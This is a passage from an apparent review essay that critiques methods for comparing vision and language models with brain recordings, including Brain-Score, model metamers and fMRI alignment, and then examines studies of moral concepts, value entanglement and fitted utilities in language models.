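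The follow-up, Leutenegger (2026), *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, is more useful because it explains why the untrained network had seemed better. The network's lead depended on a step in preparing the fMRI data. Unless researchers subtract each voxel's average response to all the pictures, the measured distance between two pictures depends heavily on how strongly each one drives V1 as a whole, which depends on its contrast. The untrained network's distances happened to reflect overall response strength even more.

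In a second dataset with eight people, the untrained network scored 0.116 higher than the trained one with the averages left in, but 0.009 lower once Leutenegger removed the effect of response strength. With ridge regression instead of RSA, the trained network scored higher in all eight people. But a simple description of each picture's brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks in that test. A modest V1 score therefore shows little about a network unless the study also reports how well such simple properties predict V1.

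### Would the method recognise the right model?

More generally, a high score may not identify how the brain works. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) noted that Brain-Score results varied little across very different trained networks, with standard deviations of 0.021 for V2, 0.023 for V4 and 0.016 for IT. Scores varied more for V1, because networks with known properties of V1 built in did clearly better.

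They then replaced the brain with a network whose workings they knew:

1. Choose one of six networks as the stand-in brain. Three were convolutional, one was CORnet-S, one was a vision transformer and one was an MLP-Mixer, which combines information across patches of a picture in yet another way.
2. "Record" from 3,000 neurons in one of its layers while it processes 3,200 pictures of objects, similar to those used in Brain-Score.
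3. Treat all six designs as candidate models of this "brain". The candidate with the correct design is normally a separately trained copy, with different starting weights.
4. Score every candidate in the usual way and check whether the correct design comes first.

These conditions are much easier than those in a real laboratory, because the stand-in has no noise and the right answer is among the candidates. With linear regression, the correct design scored highest for most layers, but another design scored higher for several layers of three of the networks. When the stand-in was ResNet18, which has no recurrence, the best candidate was sometimes CORnet-S. A neuroscientist with these results would have wrongly concluded that the "brain" had recurrent connections.

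This is a serious problem for arguments that use small differences in predictivity as evidence about the brain's wiring, including the argument for recurrence based on CORnet-S. It is less of a problem for the claim that networks and brains represent pictures alike, because two networks with different wiring might have learned the same representation, and they should then get the same score. We can't tell from the experiment whether regression gives similar scores to different representations or the networks are too similar to separate.

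CKA did better than regression and ranked the correct design first for every stand-in that Han and colleagues tested. Some wrong candidates scored nearly as high, even when the correct one was an exact copy of the stand-in. The results of both methods also depended on the kind of pictures given to the networks.

Conwell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from real brain data. Many of their models predicted brain activity about equally well despite having clearly different representations, which suggests that the usual methods of linking models to brains "may be too flexible". Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, found a match between high-level visual cortex and language models. These models don't process images, so they have no visual mechanism in common with the brain.

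### Inputs that only the model confuses

Standard predictivity tests barely examine invariances, the changes to an input that don't affect a system's response. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested them directly. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces almost the same activity in a chosen layer as a natural input does. To make one, researchers start with noise and gradually adjust it until the layer's activity matches its response to, for example, a photograph of an elephant.

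The network then has to treat the two inputs alike from that layer onwards, so it classifies both as elephants. If people's visual systems ignored the same differences, people would see an elephant in both too. But metamers from the late layers of both vision and hearing models were often unrecognisable to people. Changes to training made the metamers easier to recognise but did not eliminate the difference between models and people. The recognisability of a model's metamers was also only weakly related to how well the model predicted brain recordings.

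A network can predict brain responses well and still have metamers that people can't recognise, because predictivity is tested on ordinary pictures. The network can respond to photographs of elephants much as a brain does while relying partly on patterns that mean nothing to people. In photographs these patterns and the animals occur together, as colour and shape did in the coloured-digit experiment with stitched networks, so the test can't separate them. Metamers can, because they contain the patterns without a recognisable animal.

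Other networks also often failed to recognise a model's metamers. This counts against the idea that networks converge on one complete representation that people don't share. Each network seems to have its own peculiarities in addition to whatever it shares with others.

### Using another brain as the standard

People's brains differ from one another, so we can't expect a network to match a brain perfectly. Under the proposed NeuroAI Turing Test, a model passes if it resembles a brain as closely as another brain does. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann et al., 2026) applied this standard to 47 vision models, using fMRI data from ten people who had watched more than a thousand three-second videos.

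With linear prediction, the best models matched or exceeded the agreement between two people in almost every region. They included V-JEPA 2, which learns to predict missing parts of videos, as well as CLIP and a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes. With RSA, the models did not generally reach this level.

Another person's brain recordings are a weak standard for a network to exceed, because they are noisy and so predict anyone else's poorly, whereas a network's activity contains no measurement noise. Höfling and colleagues also calculated a standard in which the average of nine people's recordings predicts the tenth person's. Averaging removes much of the noise, so this standard is substantially higher.

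Their main proposal is to look at several regions together. V1 in one person predicts V1 in another well, nearby regions less well, and distant regions differently again. A model layer that resembles V1 should have the same pattern. The table shows an invented case:

| Predictor | V1 | V2 | V4 | Face region | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | – |
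| Model X | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.995 |
| Model Y | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.37 |

The two models predict V1 equally well, so an ordinary ranking can't separate them. But model Y also predicts the face region almost as well as it predicts V1. Activity in V1 itself doesn't predict the face region that well, so model Y is a poor model of V1, though it is useful for predicting brain activity.

The patterns were very similar across people but differed between regions. For six regions, they also matched the density of nerve fibres between regions, measured in 1,065 other people, better than chance. No model reproduced the patterns as well as another person's brain did. V-JEPA 2, which had the highest ordinary scores, reproduced them poorly for most regions.

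This is the best evidence so far that ordinary scores overstate how brain-like a model is, but the new test has weaknesses. A correlation doesn't depend on the size of the differences between regions, so a model with scores of 0.90, 0.89, 0.86 and 0.83 in the table would correlate perfectly with the brain's pattern, even though it predicts every region almost equally well. The comparison may also favour brains for reasons unrelated to how they represent the videos. People watching the same video tend to look at the same places and become alert at the same moments. This could affect many regions similarly in everyone, but a model has no eye movements or alertness.

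### How defenders of the comparison reply

Supporters of the approach can point to some predictions that have held outside the original data. Kubilius and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers used networks to design pictures that would drive a monkey's visual neurons in a chosen way. A network that merely happened to correlate with the brain on a fixed set of photographs would be unlikely to succeed. Success shows that the match extends to pictures made for the purpose, though a network could succeed without using the same mechanism as the brain.

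A second reply is that if linear regression is too flexible a map, researchers can use a stricter one and decide how strict it should be by comparing brains with each other. In 2025, Thobani and colleagues proposed looking for a type of map that is flexible enough to predict one animal's brain activity from another's but specific enough to separate different brain regions. Höfling and colleagues see their own test as complementary because it works with any type of map.

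The third reply is that different networks should get similar scores if they have converged. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions that many networks shared best matched human fMRI data. Removing all but the ten or so most widely shared dimensions from a network had little effect on its similarity to the brain. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* also cites evidence that what networks share matches visual cortex better than what is specific to one model.

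If so, the scores that Han and colleagues compared differ little because all the networks share the few dimensions that the brain comparison detects and differ in others. This is good evidence for convergence on those dimensions. It also means that the comparison detects very little, since ten dimensions can describe only a coarse layout of the visual world. Vision and language models agree at a similarly coarse level.

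These dimensions also may not be the most important ones. *Representation Biases* reports that networks represent some features much more strongly than others, depending on factors such as how simple or common the features are. A comparison dominated by the strong features could miss weaker ones that matter just as much for what the network or the brain does.

Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle would predict a closer match than this coarse one, since harder tasks should force better networks closer to the brain's solution. Höfling and colleagues accept the principle but think that applying it this way is hard to square with recent results, in which more accurate networks are no longer better at predicting neural responses. They suggest that brains and networks share general-purpose features because natural scenes have strong regularities, but use those features differently to solve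 particular tasks.

This account is more plausible on present evidence because it explains both why so many networks score alike and why the most accurate ones have stopped improving. Removing the ten most common dimensions from every network and from the recordings would test it. If more capable networks then predicted the remaining activity better than weaker ones, the match between brains and networks would go beyond features that almost any visual system learns.

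## Comparisons with human language areas and whole-brain recordings

Monkeys cannot follow a story, so researchers who compare language models with brains have to record from people. Most use fMRI, and a few use electrocorticography (ECoG), which places electrodes on the surface of the brain. ECoG is precise in both space and time, as *Linguistics and human brain* notes, but only patients who need the electrodes for medical reasons can take part. Electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, is fast and cheap but blurs together the activity of large areas.

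Language also unfolds in time. Researchers often show monkeys each picture dozens of times and average the responses, but most language studies present a sentence only once, and a person who reads it again already knows how it ends. The fMRI signal lags several seconds behind the words. Scans taken close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading, and a careless researcher can mistake this similarity for a match with a model.

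Researchers can use the sequence of visual areas from V1 to IT as an independent check on vision models, but they have no comparable sequence for language models. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that the brain's stages of language processing are too poorly understood to say what a successful match between model and brain would look like.

### A language model at the noise ceiling

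Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models with recordings from the language network, a set of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of made-up words. They scored the models by linear prediction, as in the studies of vision. GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, scored best overall.

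| What people did | Recording | People | Noise ceiling | GPT2-XL, share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read short passages, one sentence at a time | fMRI | 10 | 0.32 | about 100% |
| Read single sentences, one word at a time | ECoG | 5 | 0.17 | about 100% |
| Listened to five-minute stories | fMRI | 5 | 0.20 | 32% |

With so few repetitions, Schrimpf and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling from other people's brains:

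1. Choose one person as the target.
2. Predict that person's responses from the recordings of the others, with the same kind of regression as for the models.
3. Repeat this with groups of different sizes. The predictions improve as the group grows, but by less each time.
4. Extend the curve to an infinitely large group and take its final value as the ceiling.

A ceiling of 0.32 is a correlation, so a model that reaches it accounts for about 0.32², or 10 per cent, of the variation in the recordings. For the ECoG data the figure is 3 per cent. The ceiling for recordings from monkey IT is 0.82, which corresponds to 67 per cent of the variation. So although GPT2-XL predicted a person's responses about as well as recordings from an unlimited number of other people would, its predictions were not very accurate. The ceilings for the ECoG and story data are extrapolations from only five people.

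Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the recordings better (a correlation of 0.44). Performance on other language tasks, such as judging grammar, showed no such relation. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is also optimised for prediction. They also found that an untrained GPT2-XL reached about half of the ceiling, and suggested that its design alone made it somewhat brain-like.

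### Predicting the next word, or representing language in general

*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* likewise treats next-word predictors as possible models of how the brain codes language, whereas earlier work had used language models mainly as tools for finding meaning in brain recordings. The idea appeals to supporters of predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects its errors.

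Antonello and Huth (2024) offer another explanation in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* To predict the next word well, a network has to represent parts of speech, topics, who "she" refers to and much else. A representation with all this information helps predict many things, including brain activity, even if the brain learned its own representation for a purpose other than predicting words.

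Antonello and Huth took 97 representations from language models, translation models and programs that label words, and compared them with fMRI from five people who had listened to about five hours of podcasts. Representations that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting the fMRI responses (a correlation of 0.85). To measure how general each representation was, Antonello and Huth trained a small network to compress ordinary word vectors into 20 numbers that kept the information needed to reproduce it, then tested how well those numbers could reproduce the other 96. This generality score correlated with brain prediction just as strongly, at 0.86.

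Finally, they used the same method to measure how well each representation could reproduce a middle layer of a model that translates English into German. These scores had a correlation of 0.78 with how well the representations predicted brain activity. None of the English-speaking listeners spoke fluent German, and nobody concludes from this correlation that they were translating the podcasts. The argument that the brain predicts the next word has the same form, so a correlation of this kind can't show what the brain is trying to do.

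Antonello and Huth also compared layers within GPT-2. Next-word prediction improves almost steadily up to the last layer, but brain prediction peaks 60 to 80 per cent of the way through and then drops sharply. In the 12-layer version, adding the last layer to the ninth explained no further brain activity anywhere in the cortex. If the brain represented next-word predictions the way GPT-2 does, some region should have matched the last layer better.

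This second argument is weaker than the first because the brain might predict ideas rather than exact words, or store its predictions differently from a layer that has to rank tens of thousands of word fragments. Antonello and Huth find this plausible but ask supporters to say what such a theory would rule out. They also accept that fMRI may be too slow to detect the predictions, and do not present their results as evidence against predictive coding itself.

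The second explanation, that brain and model match because some representations are useful for almost any language task, is more favourable to the platonic representation hypothesis. It is close to the multitask argument of Huh and colleagues. A match that arose because both predict words would be little evidence about systems with other objectives.

### How much simple properties of the text explain

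These comparisons all assume that the scores reflect language processing. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, using the same three datasets as Schrimpf and colleagues.

Feghhi and colleagues first examined how researchers divide the data into training and test sets. Earlier studies of the passage data had used shuffled splits, which might put the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage about beekeeping in the training set and the third in the test set. Because scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other, a model can predict the third scan fairly well just from the fact that it belongs to the same passage as the other three. Feghhi and colleagues instead kept each passage entirely in one set or the other.

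To measure the effect of shuffling, they built features that contain no words. Each passage has its own code, and neighbouring sentences within it have similar codes. With shuffled splits, these features predicted the brain better than GPT2-XL did, and accounted for 82 and 63 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained in the two passage experiments. Some of this predictive power may come from a real response to the topic, which sentences in a passage share, but shuffled splits can't separate that response from slow drift in the signal. Shuffled splits also nearly reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. The first and last layers did best with shuffled splits, while the middle layers did best with whole passages held out.

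Even with the better splits, the question remains which properties of the text produce the match. Feghhi and colleagues added simple features one group at a time and calculated

share explained = 1 − (R² of simple features with GPT-2 − R² of simple features) / R² of GPT-2 alone

If GPT-2 alone explains 5 per cent of the variation, the simple features alone explain 6 per cent and both together explain 6.5 per cent, then GPT-2 adds 0.5 percentage points to what the simple features explain. The simple features therefore account for 1 − 0.5/5, or 90 per cent, of the variation that GPT-2 explains. In the real data, GPT2-XL alone explained only 3 to 4 per cent of the variation in an average voxel.

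| Features, added in turn | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| Static word vectors | 81% | 90% |
| Word senses (such as a computer mouse or an animal) | 86% | 93% |
| Sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

A static word vector is the same in every sentence, so most of the match does not depend on how words combine. The untrained network did even worse, since sentence length and position accounted for 98 to 100 per cent of what it explained. It represents both by accident. One of its functions turns random inputs into outputs that are slightly positive on average, so adding up the vectors of a sentence gives a larger total for a longer sentence. GPT-2 also adds a fixed vector for each position in the text, which gives sentences at the same position similar representations. These findings remove most of the reason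 to think that the design itself is brain-like.

In the ECoG data, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82 per cent of what the trained GPT2-XL explained. In the story data, GPT2-XL did no better than guessing the average response when Feghhi and colleagues held out whole stories.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that GPT-2 builds up sentences as the brain does. They are weaker evidence against the claim that brains and models represent meaning alike, because static word vectors are themselves learned representations of what words mean. The ECoG signal changes steadily over a sentence, probably because the reader is putting its meaning together, so word position is not purely a nuisance variable. But a model can match that change just by counting words. Feghhi and colleagues add that complex features might matter more in datasets with many hours of recordings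 per person. Antonello and Huth had such data and tested on whole stories that were not used in fitting, so shuffling can't explain their scores.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) later applied a stricter test, requiring a model to beat both a baseline of simple properties and the best of eight controls, including random features and the model's own features shifted in time. No model passed in any of 414 comparisons with MEG, ECoG and other intracranial recordings. To check the method, Jia compared repeated recordings in one dataset with each other and found the expected agreement.

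But only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation between predicted and real activity, so most of the models had failed before the controls were applied. The best of eight noisy controls will also often beat a weak but real effect by luck, and some of the controls, such as features from a mislabelled layer, contain plenty of information about the words. Jia does not draw a general conclusion about language models, and the result is better read as a warning about weak data than as evidence that there is no match.

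### Size, training and the middle layers

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025 to see whether they support the platonic representation hypothesis. If models converge on a representation of the world, and brains represent the same world, then larger and more broadly trained models should match brains better. The review concludes that they generally do, though not uniformly.

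In one of these studies, each tenfold increase in model size raised neural predictivity by about the same amount. Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, found a similar trend using RSA on 23 models, along with gains from more training data and from further training on human preferences.

However, larger models usually have wider layers, and a regression with more inputs can fit more. Lin and colleagues, whose study is also in the review, therefore compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width, and the benefit of size shrank or even reversed. This is a serious objection because the comparison controls for width, unlike the raw scores.

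The evidence on training is mixed too. Hosseini and colleagues found that training on 100 million words, about what a child might hear, gave nearly the best possible match to brain activity, and that further gains in next-word prediction did not improve it. Aw and colleagues reported that models trained to follow instructions matched brain activity 6 per cent better on average, while another study found no significant benefit when comparing models of equal size. Feghhi and colleagues list the Hosseini and Aw studies among those that used shuffled splits on the passage data, so the figures from both need checking with whole passages held out. The review does not mention this problem, and because it sorts studies by whether they agree with each hypothesis, it gives flawed comparisons as much weight as sound ones.

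The advantage of middle layers is better supported, since it appears in many models and datasets, including those of Antonello and Huth. López-Cardona and colleagues think middle layers may be closer to the underlying structure of the world, while the last layers specialise in the training task. The second half of that explanation is enough by itself, because middle layers could match the brain best by containing the most general information about language, whether or not that information reflects the world beyond language.

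*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tests for a causal link between brain similarity and language ability by training language models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting words well on the same texts. These models did worse on other language tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar, and the paper concludes that similarity to the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. A more modest reading is that the information that predicts brain activity is mostly about words and sentences, so removing it would harm a model's language skills even if the brain's way of representing it had no special importance.

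### Models trained on EEG

Another approach is to train networks on brain recordings and test whether they converge with each other. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 EEG models from five families, all trained by other groups on large collections of recordings. The test recordings came from six people watching the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and were cut into windows of 5 to 10 seconds. For each window, vision models received the video and language models received a set of machine-written captions.

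Brain activity and the pictures on the screen both change little from one time window to the next, so their representations can look similar merely because both change slowly. Ordinary null calibration shuffles the windows, which destroys this smoothness and sets the chance level too low. Waehner and colleagues instead shifted one whole sequence relative to the other, moving whatever fell off the end back to the start. This preserves each sequence's smoothness but pairs the brain activity with the wrong scenes. They then compared the real score with the scores from every possible shift.

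In the earlier comparison of vision and language models by Gröger and colleagues, correction largely removed the trend in CKA but left the trend in shared neighbours. For the EEG models, by contrast, all 78 pairs from different families still agreed more than chance on nearest neighbours after correction, and 75 did so on CKA. On both measures, models whose activity revealed more about standard properties of the EEG signal, such as the strength of its slow and fast rhythms, were more similar to models from other families. The number of parameters was not consistently related to this similarity.

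The agreement is modest. Average neighbour scores with other families were between 0.04 and 0.08, or at most about two shared neighbours for every five windows. A fairly simple explanation is that all the models receive the same recording, so those that preserve more of it should resemble each other more. The study does not include untrained EEG models, which would show how much of the similarity comes from the shared input.

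The study finds some agreement between EEG models and models of vision and language. Many but not all pairs scored higher than the time-shifted comparison, and the margin was small for shared neighbours. Larger EEG models did not agree more closely with the vision and language models. For one family of EEG models, the neighbour score with DINOv2 rose with size, but the score for shifted sequences rose just as fast, so the larger models had only become more sensitive to slow change.

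EEG models that revealed more about the signal tended to have higher CKA with language models, while the neighbour score showed no consistent trend. This is the opposite of what the Aristotelian hypothesis would suggest. Waehner and colleagues speculate that sights and sounds determine which EEG windows are close neighbours, while a weaker effect of meaning is spread over the whole set. They did not test this explanation. The finding also needs repeating, because it comes from 14 models and one television series, and was one of a dozen such trends examined.

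They also compared the vision and language models directly with fMRI from the same viewers. The models and fMRI agreed on neighbours well above chance, and considerably more clearly than the models and EEG did. But again, the chance level changed almost exactly as the score did from smaller to larger models. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding, from a different method, that the apparent advantage of larger models can come from something other than a better representation of language.

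### What the recordings can show about meaning and motivation

Together, these studies support a match in word meaning more firmly than a match in sentence structure. Some of the better evidence comes from comparing different languages or different ways of presenting a concept, where spelling and word order can't easily explain the results. Zada and colleagues, in a study covered by the review, found that models trained separately on different languages had similar representations apart from a rotation, and that a model of one language could predict the brain activity of people listening to another with little loss. Ryskina and colleagues found voxels that respond consistently to the same concept in different forms, such as a sentence or a picture, and language models predicted these voxels' responses well.

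These comparisons show little about motivation, because the experiments give people almost nothing to want or decide. Antonello and Huth's listeners only had to pay attention. A hungry person and a person who has just eaten both understand "there is cake in the kitchen", and a model that perfectly predicted activity in their language areas would still not show which of them will go and eat it. The usual procedure also selects areas because they respond to sentences, which leaves out much of the brain involved in choosing and acting.

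Meek and colleagues, also covered in the review, fine-tuned language models on either moral reasoning or fMRI recordings of people making moral judgements. Neither consistently improved the models' match with the brain or their performance on moral questions. A better match would have shown that a model contains information about how people judge actions, but a model could have that information whatever goals its own behaviour served.

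## Whether networks share concepts of value with one another and with people

A person can understand that keeping a lost wallet is wrong, say that honesty matters to them, and keep the wallet anyway. A language model's internal evaluative concepts, stated values and choices can also be inconsistent with one another. An internal evaluative concept is a pattern in the model's activity that tracks how good, bad or forbidden something is. A stated value is the answer the model gives when asked to judge an action or a principle. A choice is the option the model picks when it can have only one of two.

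*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) and *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) look for concepts inside models. *Value Entanglement* also uses models' ratings to check whether the concepts affect behaviour. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies stated values by asking models whether actions are permissible. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) studies choices between imagined outcomes. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also mainly studies choices, but compares them with stated values. The choices in both of these papers are hypothetical, so they are weaker evidence than what a system does when its actions have effects.

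### Finding a direction and taking it out

The simplest way to find an evaluative concept is to subtract averages:

d = average activity for good deeds − average activity for bad deeds

Cho and colleagues used 48 sentences of each kind and took the activity at the last word fragment of each sentence. They scaled d to a length of 1 and scored each new sentence by the inner product d · x, where x is the activity for that sentence. They used the same method to find a direction for grammar, from correct and incorrect sentences, and one for price, from expensive and cheap objects.

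A direction can separate good from bad without affecting anything the model does. To test for an effect, researchers change the activity along it while the model is working:

x′ = x − α(d · x)d

Suppose d is (1, 0) and x is (3, 4). With α = 1 the result is (0, 4), which removes the moral score and leaves the rest unchanged. With α = 2 it is (−3, 4), which gives a good deed an equally bad score. Cho and colleagues used α = 2 because α = 1 had no reliable effect even on moral ratings. They call this "double ablation", although it reverses the component along d instead of removing it.

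Reversing the moral direction in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, lowered the correlation between its moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. The direction evidently matters for these ratings, but the model must also have moral information that the reversal doesn't affect.

### Several moral directions with something in common

Moral Foundations Theory, an influential account in psychology, holds that people's moral judgements draw on a few basic concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson looked for a direction for each in three OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. All three are base models, which have learned only to predict text and have not had the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant.

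For each concern, Reblitz-Richardson used 40 moral sentences, each matched with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. A linear classifier learned to tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones, and its weights gave the direction for that concern. If the model only detected "something moral", all six directions would be the same, and the cosine between any two would be 1. The table gives the average cosine for one middle layer of the smallest model.

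| Set of six directions | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Random directions | about 0 |
| Non-moral properties, such as tense and topic, each with its own matched sentences | 0.013 |
| The six moral concerns, each with its own matched sentences | 0.26 |
| Non-moral properties, all compared with the same neutral sentences | 0.53 |

A cosine of 0.26 corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees, so the moral directions are distinct but have something in common. The last row shows how easily a careless comparison can produce this result, since any six properties seem related if each is contrasted with the same neutral sentences. The moral directions avoid this problem, but what they share could still be emotion, because sentences about cruelty or betrayal are also upsetting. Reblitz-Richardson did not test for this.

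Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that the six concerns fall into two groups. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people together. The models did not show this division. Six concerns can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.10 and the test could not have been significant. The difference is also tiny, since the published cosines in the layer shown in the table average 0.265 within the predicted groups and 0.260 between them. The most consistent pairing, in 10 of 16 layers, was care with sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups.

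The directions depend heavily on the sentences used to find them. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis in a larger OLMo model with 30 short scenarios that other researchers had validated on people. Each concern's direction had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the one found with the original sentences. This is well above chance in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but lower than the average cosine of about 0.4 that the same method gave between different concerns in the original set. Noise probably explains part of the low similarity, because there were only five scenarios per concern.

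These directions also separate moral sentences from neutral ones, rather than good deeds from bad. They show that a model represents what kind of moral issue a sentence raises, but they don't show that it represents how good or bad the action is. The three models have similar average cosines, and the two smaller ones share the care–sanctity pairing, but this is limited evidence of convergence because all three come from one family and learned from comparable text.

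### One kind of good mistaken for another

People can recognise that a sentence is well formed even if it describes something terrible. Cho and colleagues tested whether models can do the same. They wrote 17 sentences about actions, from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, and made four versions of each with more and more grammatical errors. In a second set, they kept the grammar the same and added an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

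In many models, ratings of grammar and morality were clearly related. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water in poor villages, despite a grammatical mistake. The influence went only one way, as bad grammar hardly affected moral ratings. Prices showed a similar effect.

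| Model | Grammar ratings with people's moral ratings | Price ratings with the model's moral ratings | Price ratings with real prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Cho and colleagues call this value entanglement. They report that it is absent in large closed models, but size does not seem to be the reason. Parameter count had almost no correlation with entanglement across the models they tested, and the fairly small GPT-OSS 20B is free of it. Models from the same family tended to resemble one another, which suggests that something about training matters more. Gemma 3 27B entangles morality with grammar but not much with price, and GPT-5.4 Nano does the reverse, so the two kinds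 of entanglement may have separate causes.

In Qwen2.5 7B, the link between moral and grammar ratings remained when Cho and colleagues controlled for how predictable each sentence was to the model. This is some evidence against the objection that the models simply give low ratings to unusual text, which includes both ungrammatical sentences and descriptions of atrocities.

The internal evidence is more mixed. In Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' scores on the moral and grammar directions correlated at up to 0.75, though this is the highest value from many layers. The correlation between moral and price scores was positive in early layers but reached −0.80 in a middle one, even though the model rated objects in virtuous sentences as more expensive. The overlap between the directions therefore doesn't explain the ratings in any simple way.

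When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral direction at the best layer, the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Grammar ratings also improved. This is good evidence that moral information was interfering with both kinds of rating. It is less clear that the interference came from the direction they found, because a reversed moral signal could also cancel moral information that reaches the answer by another route.

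Nearly all of the chat models gave moral ratings that had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the average human rating, including models that did badly on prices. But the 17 actions were ones that hardly anyone would disagree about, such as donating a kidney and selling fake cancer medicine. The correlations therefore show that the models can reproduce the moral consensus on clear cases. Contested cases would better test whether they share people's finer judgements.

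### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika and colleagues asked whether a model's choices are consistent enough to treat as the result of a single scale of preference. They repeatedly gave models two imagined outcomes and asked which one they preferred. They then assigned each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model favours it, using a method that the psychologist Louis Thurstone devised for human judgements. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, and

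P(x chosen over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A computer adjusts the utilities until the predicted probabilities match the observed choices as well as possible.

Suppose outcomes A, B and C have average utilities of 1.5, 0.5 and 0, each with a spread of 0.5. The model should choose A over B 92 per cent of the time, B over C 76 per cent of the time, and A over C 98 per cent of the time. If it chooses A over C only half the time, no set of utilities can fit all three results. A good fit therefore means that the model's choices in different comparisons are consistent with one another.

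Mazeika and colleagues reported that the fit improved in more capable models and that these models had more similar utilities, which they called utility convergence. This resembles the claim that representations converge as models become more capable, but it concerns preferences.

The second finding may partly follow from the first. Inconsistent choices give noisy utilities, and noise lowers the similarity between any two lists:

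observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is the correlation between two measurements of the same model. If the true correlation between models is always 0.8, weak models with a reliability of 0.4 will have a measured correlation of 0.32, and strong models with a reliability of 0.9 will have one of 0.72. The strong models would seem to have converged, even though their preferences were no more alike than those of the weak models. Dividing the measured correlation by the reliability, as neuroscientists divide by the noise ceiling, would correct for this.

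Other researchers doubt that such preferences are stable enough to interpret. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' apparent cultural preferences changed with the format of the question and responded erratically to instructions. Forced choices are also hard to interpret because a model with no preference must still pick something. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option is counted as indifferent. This doesn't correct for other biases, such as favouring an outcome because of its wording. The utilities usefully summarise how a model answers one kind of question, but they don't establish that it aims to bring about the outcomes it prefers.

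### Ten models and 47 people

Huang and colleagues used more realistic choices. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit on topics such as work, money and relationships. For each request, two language models wrote twenty possible actions, which the researchers arranged into five questions with four options each. Every option expressed one of the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include security, benevolence, power and tradition. Ten models from 2024 and 2025, half of them American and half Chinese, answered the questions, and the researchers counted how often each model chose each value.

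These ten-number profiles were almost identical across models, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. Between pairs of people, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

Part of this contrast arises because most models answered all 15,000 questions, while each person answered only about 107. If someone chooses a value 10 per cent of the time on average, chance alone will shift that share by about 2.9 percentage points over 107 questions, compared with 0.24 points over 15,000. If the shares of the ten values vary by about 3 points, the profiles of two people with the same underlying preferences would have an expected correlation of only about 0.52, whereas those of two models with the same preferences would reach 0.99. People surely do differ more than these models, but a fair comparison would score each model on 107 questions.

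A matching profile also doesn't mean the models gave the same advice. If one model chose security in a dilemma about a job and benevolence in a dilemma about a parent, and another did the opposite, their totals would be equal. Agreement on individual questions would be stronger evidence of shared values.

The models' average profile had a correlation of 0.99 with that of the 47 people. The models have therefore converged on roughly the choices that people make on average, rather than on an unusual set of values of their own. They show little of the variety found among people. The options for some values may simply have been better advice, in which case almost anyone would choose them more often.

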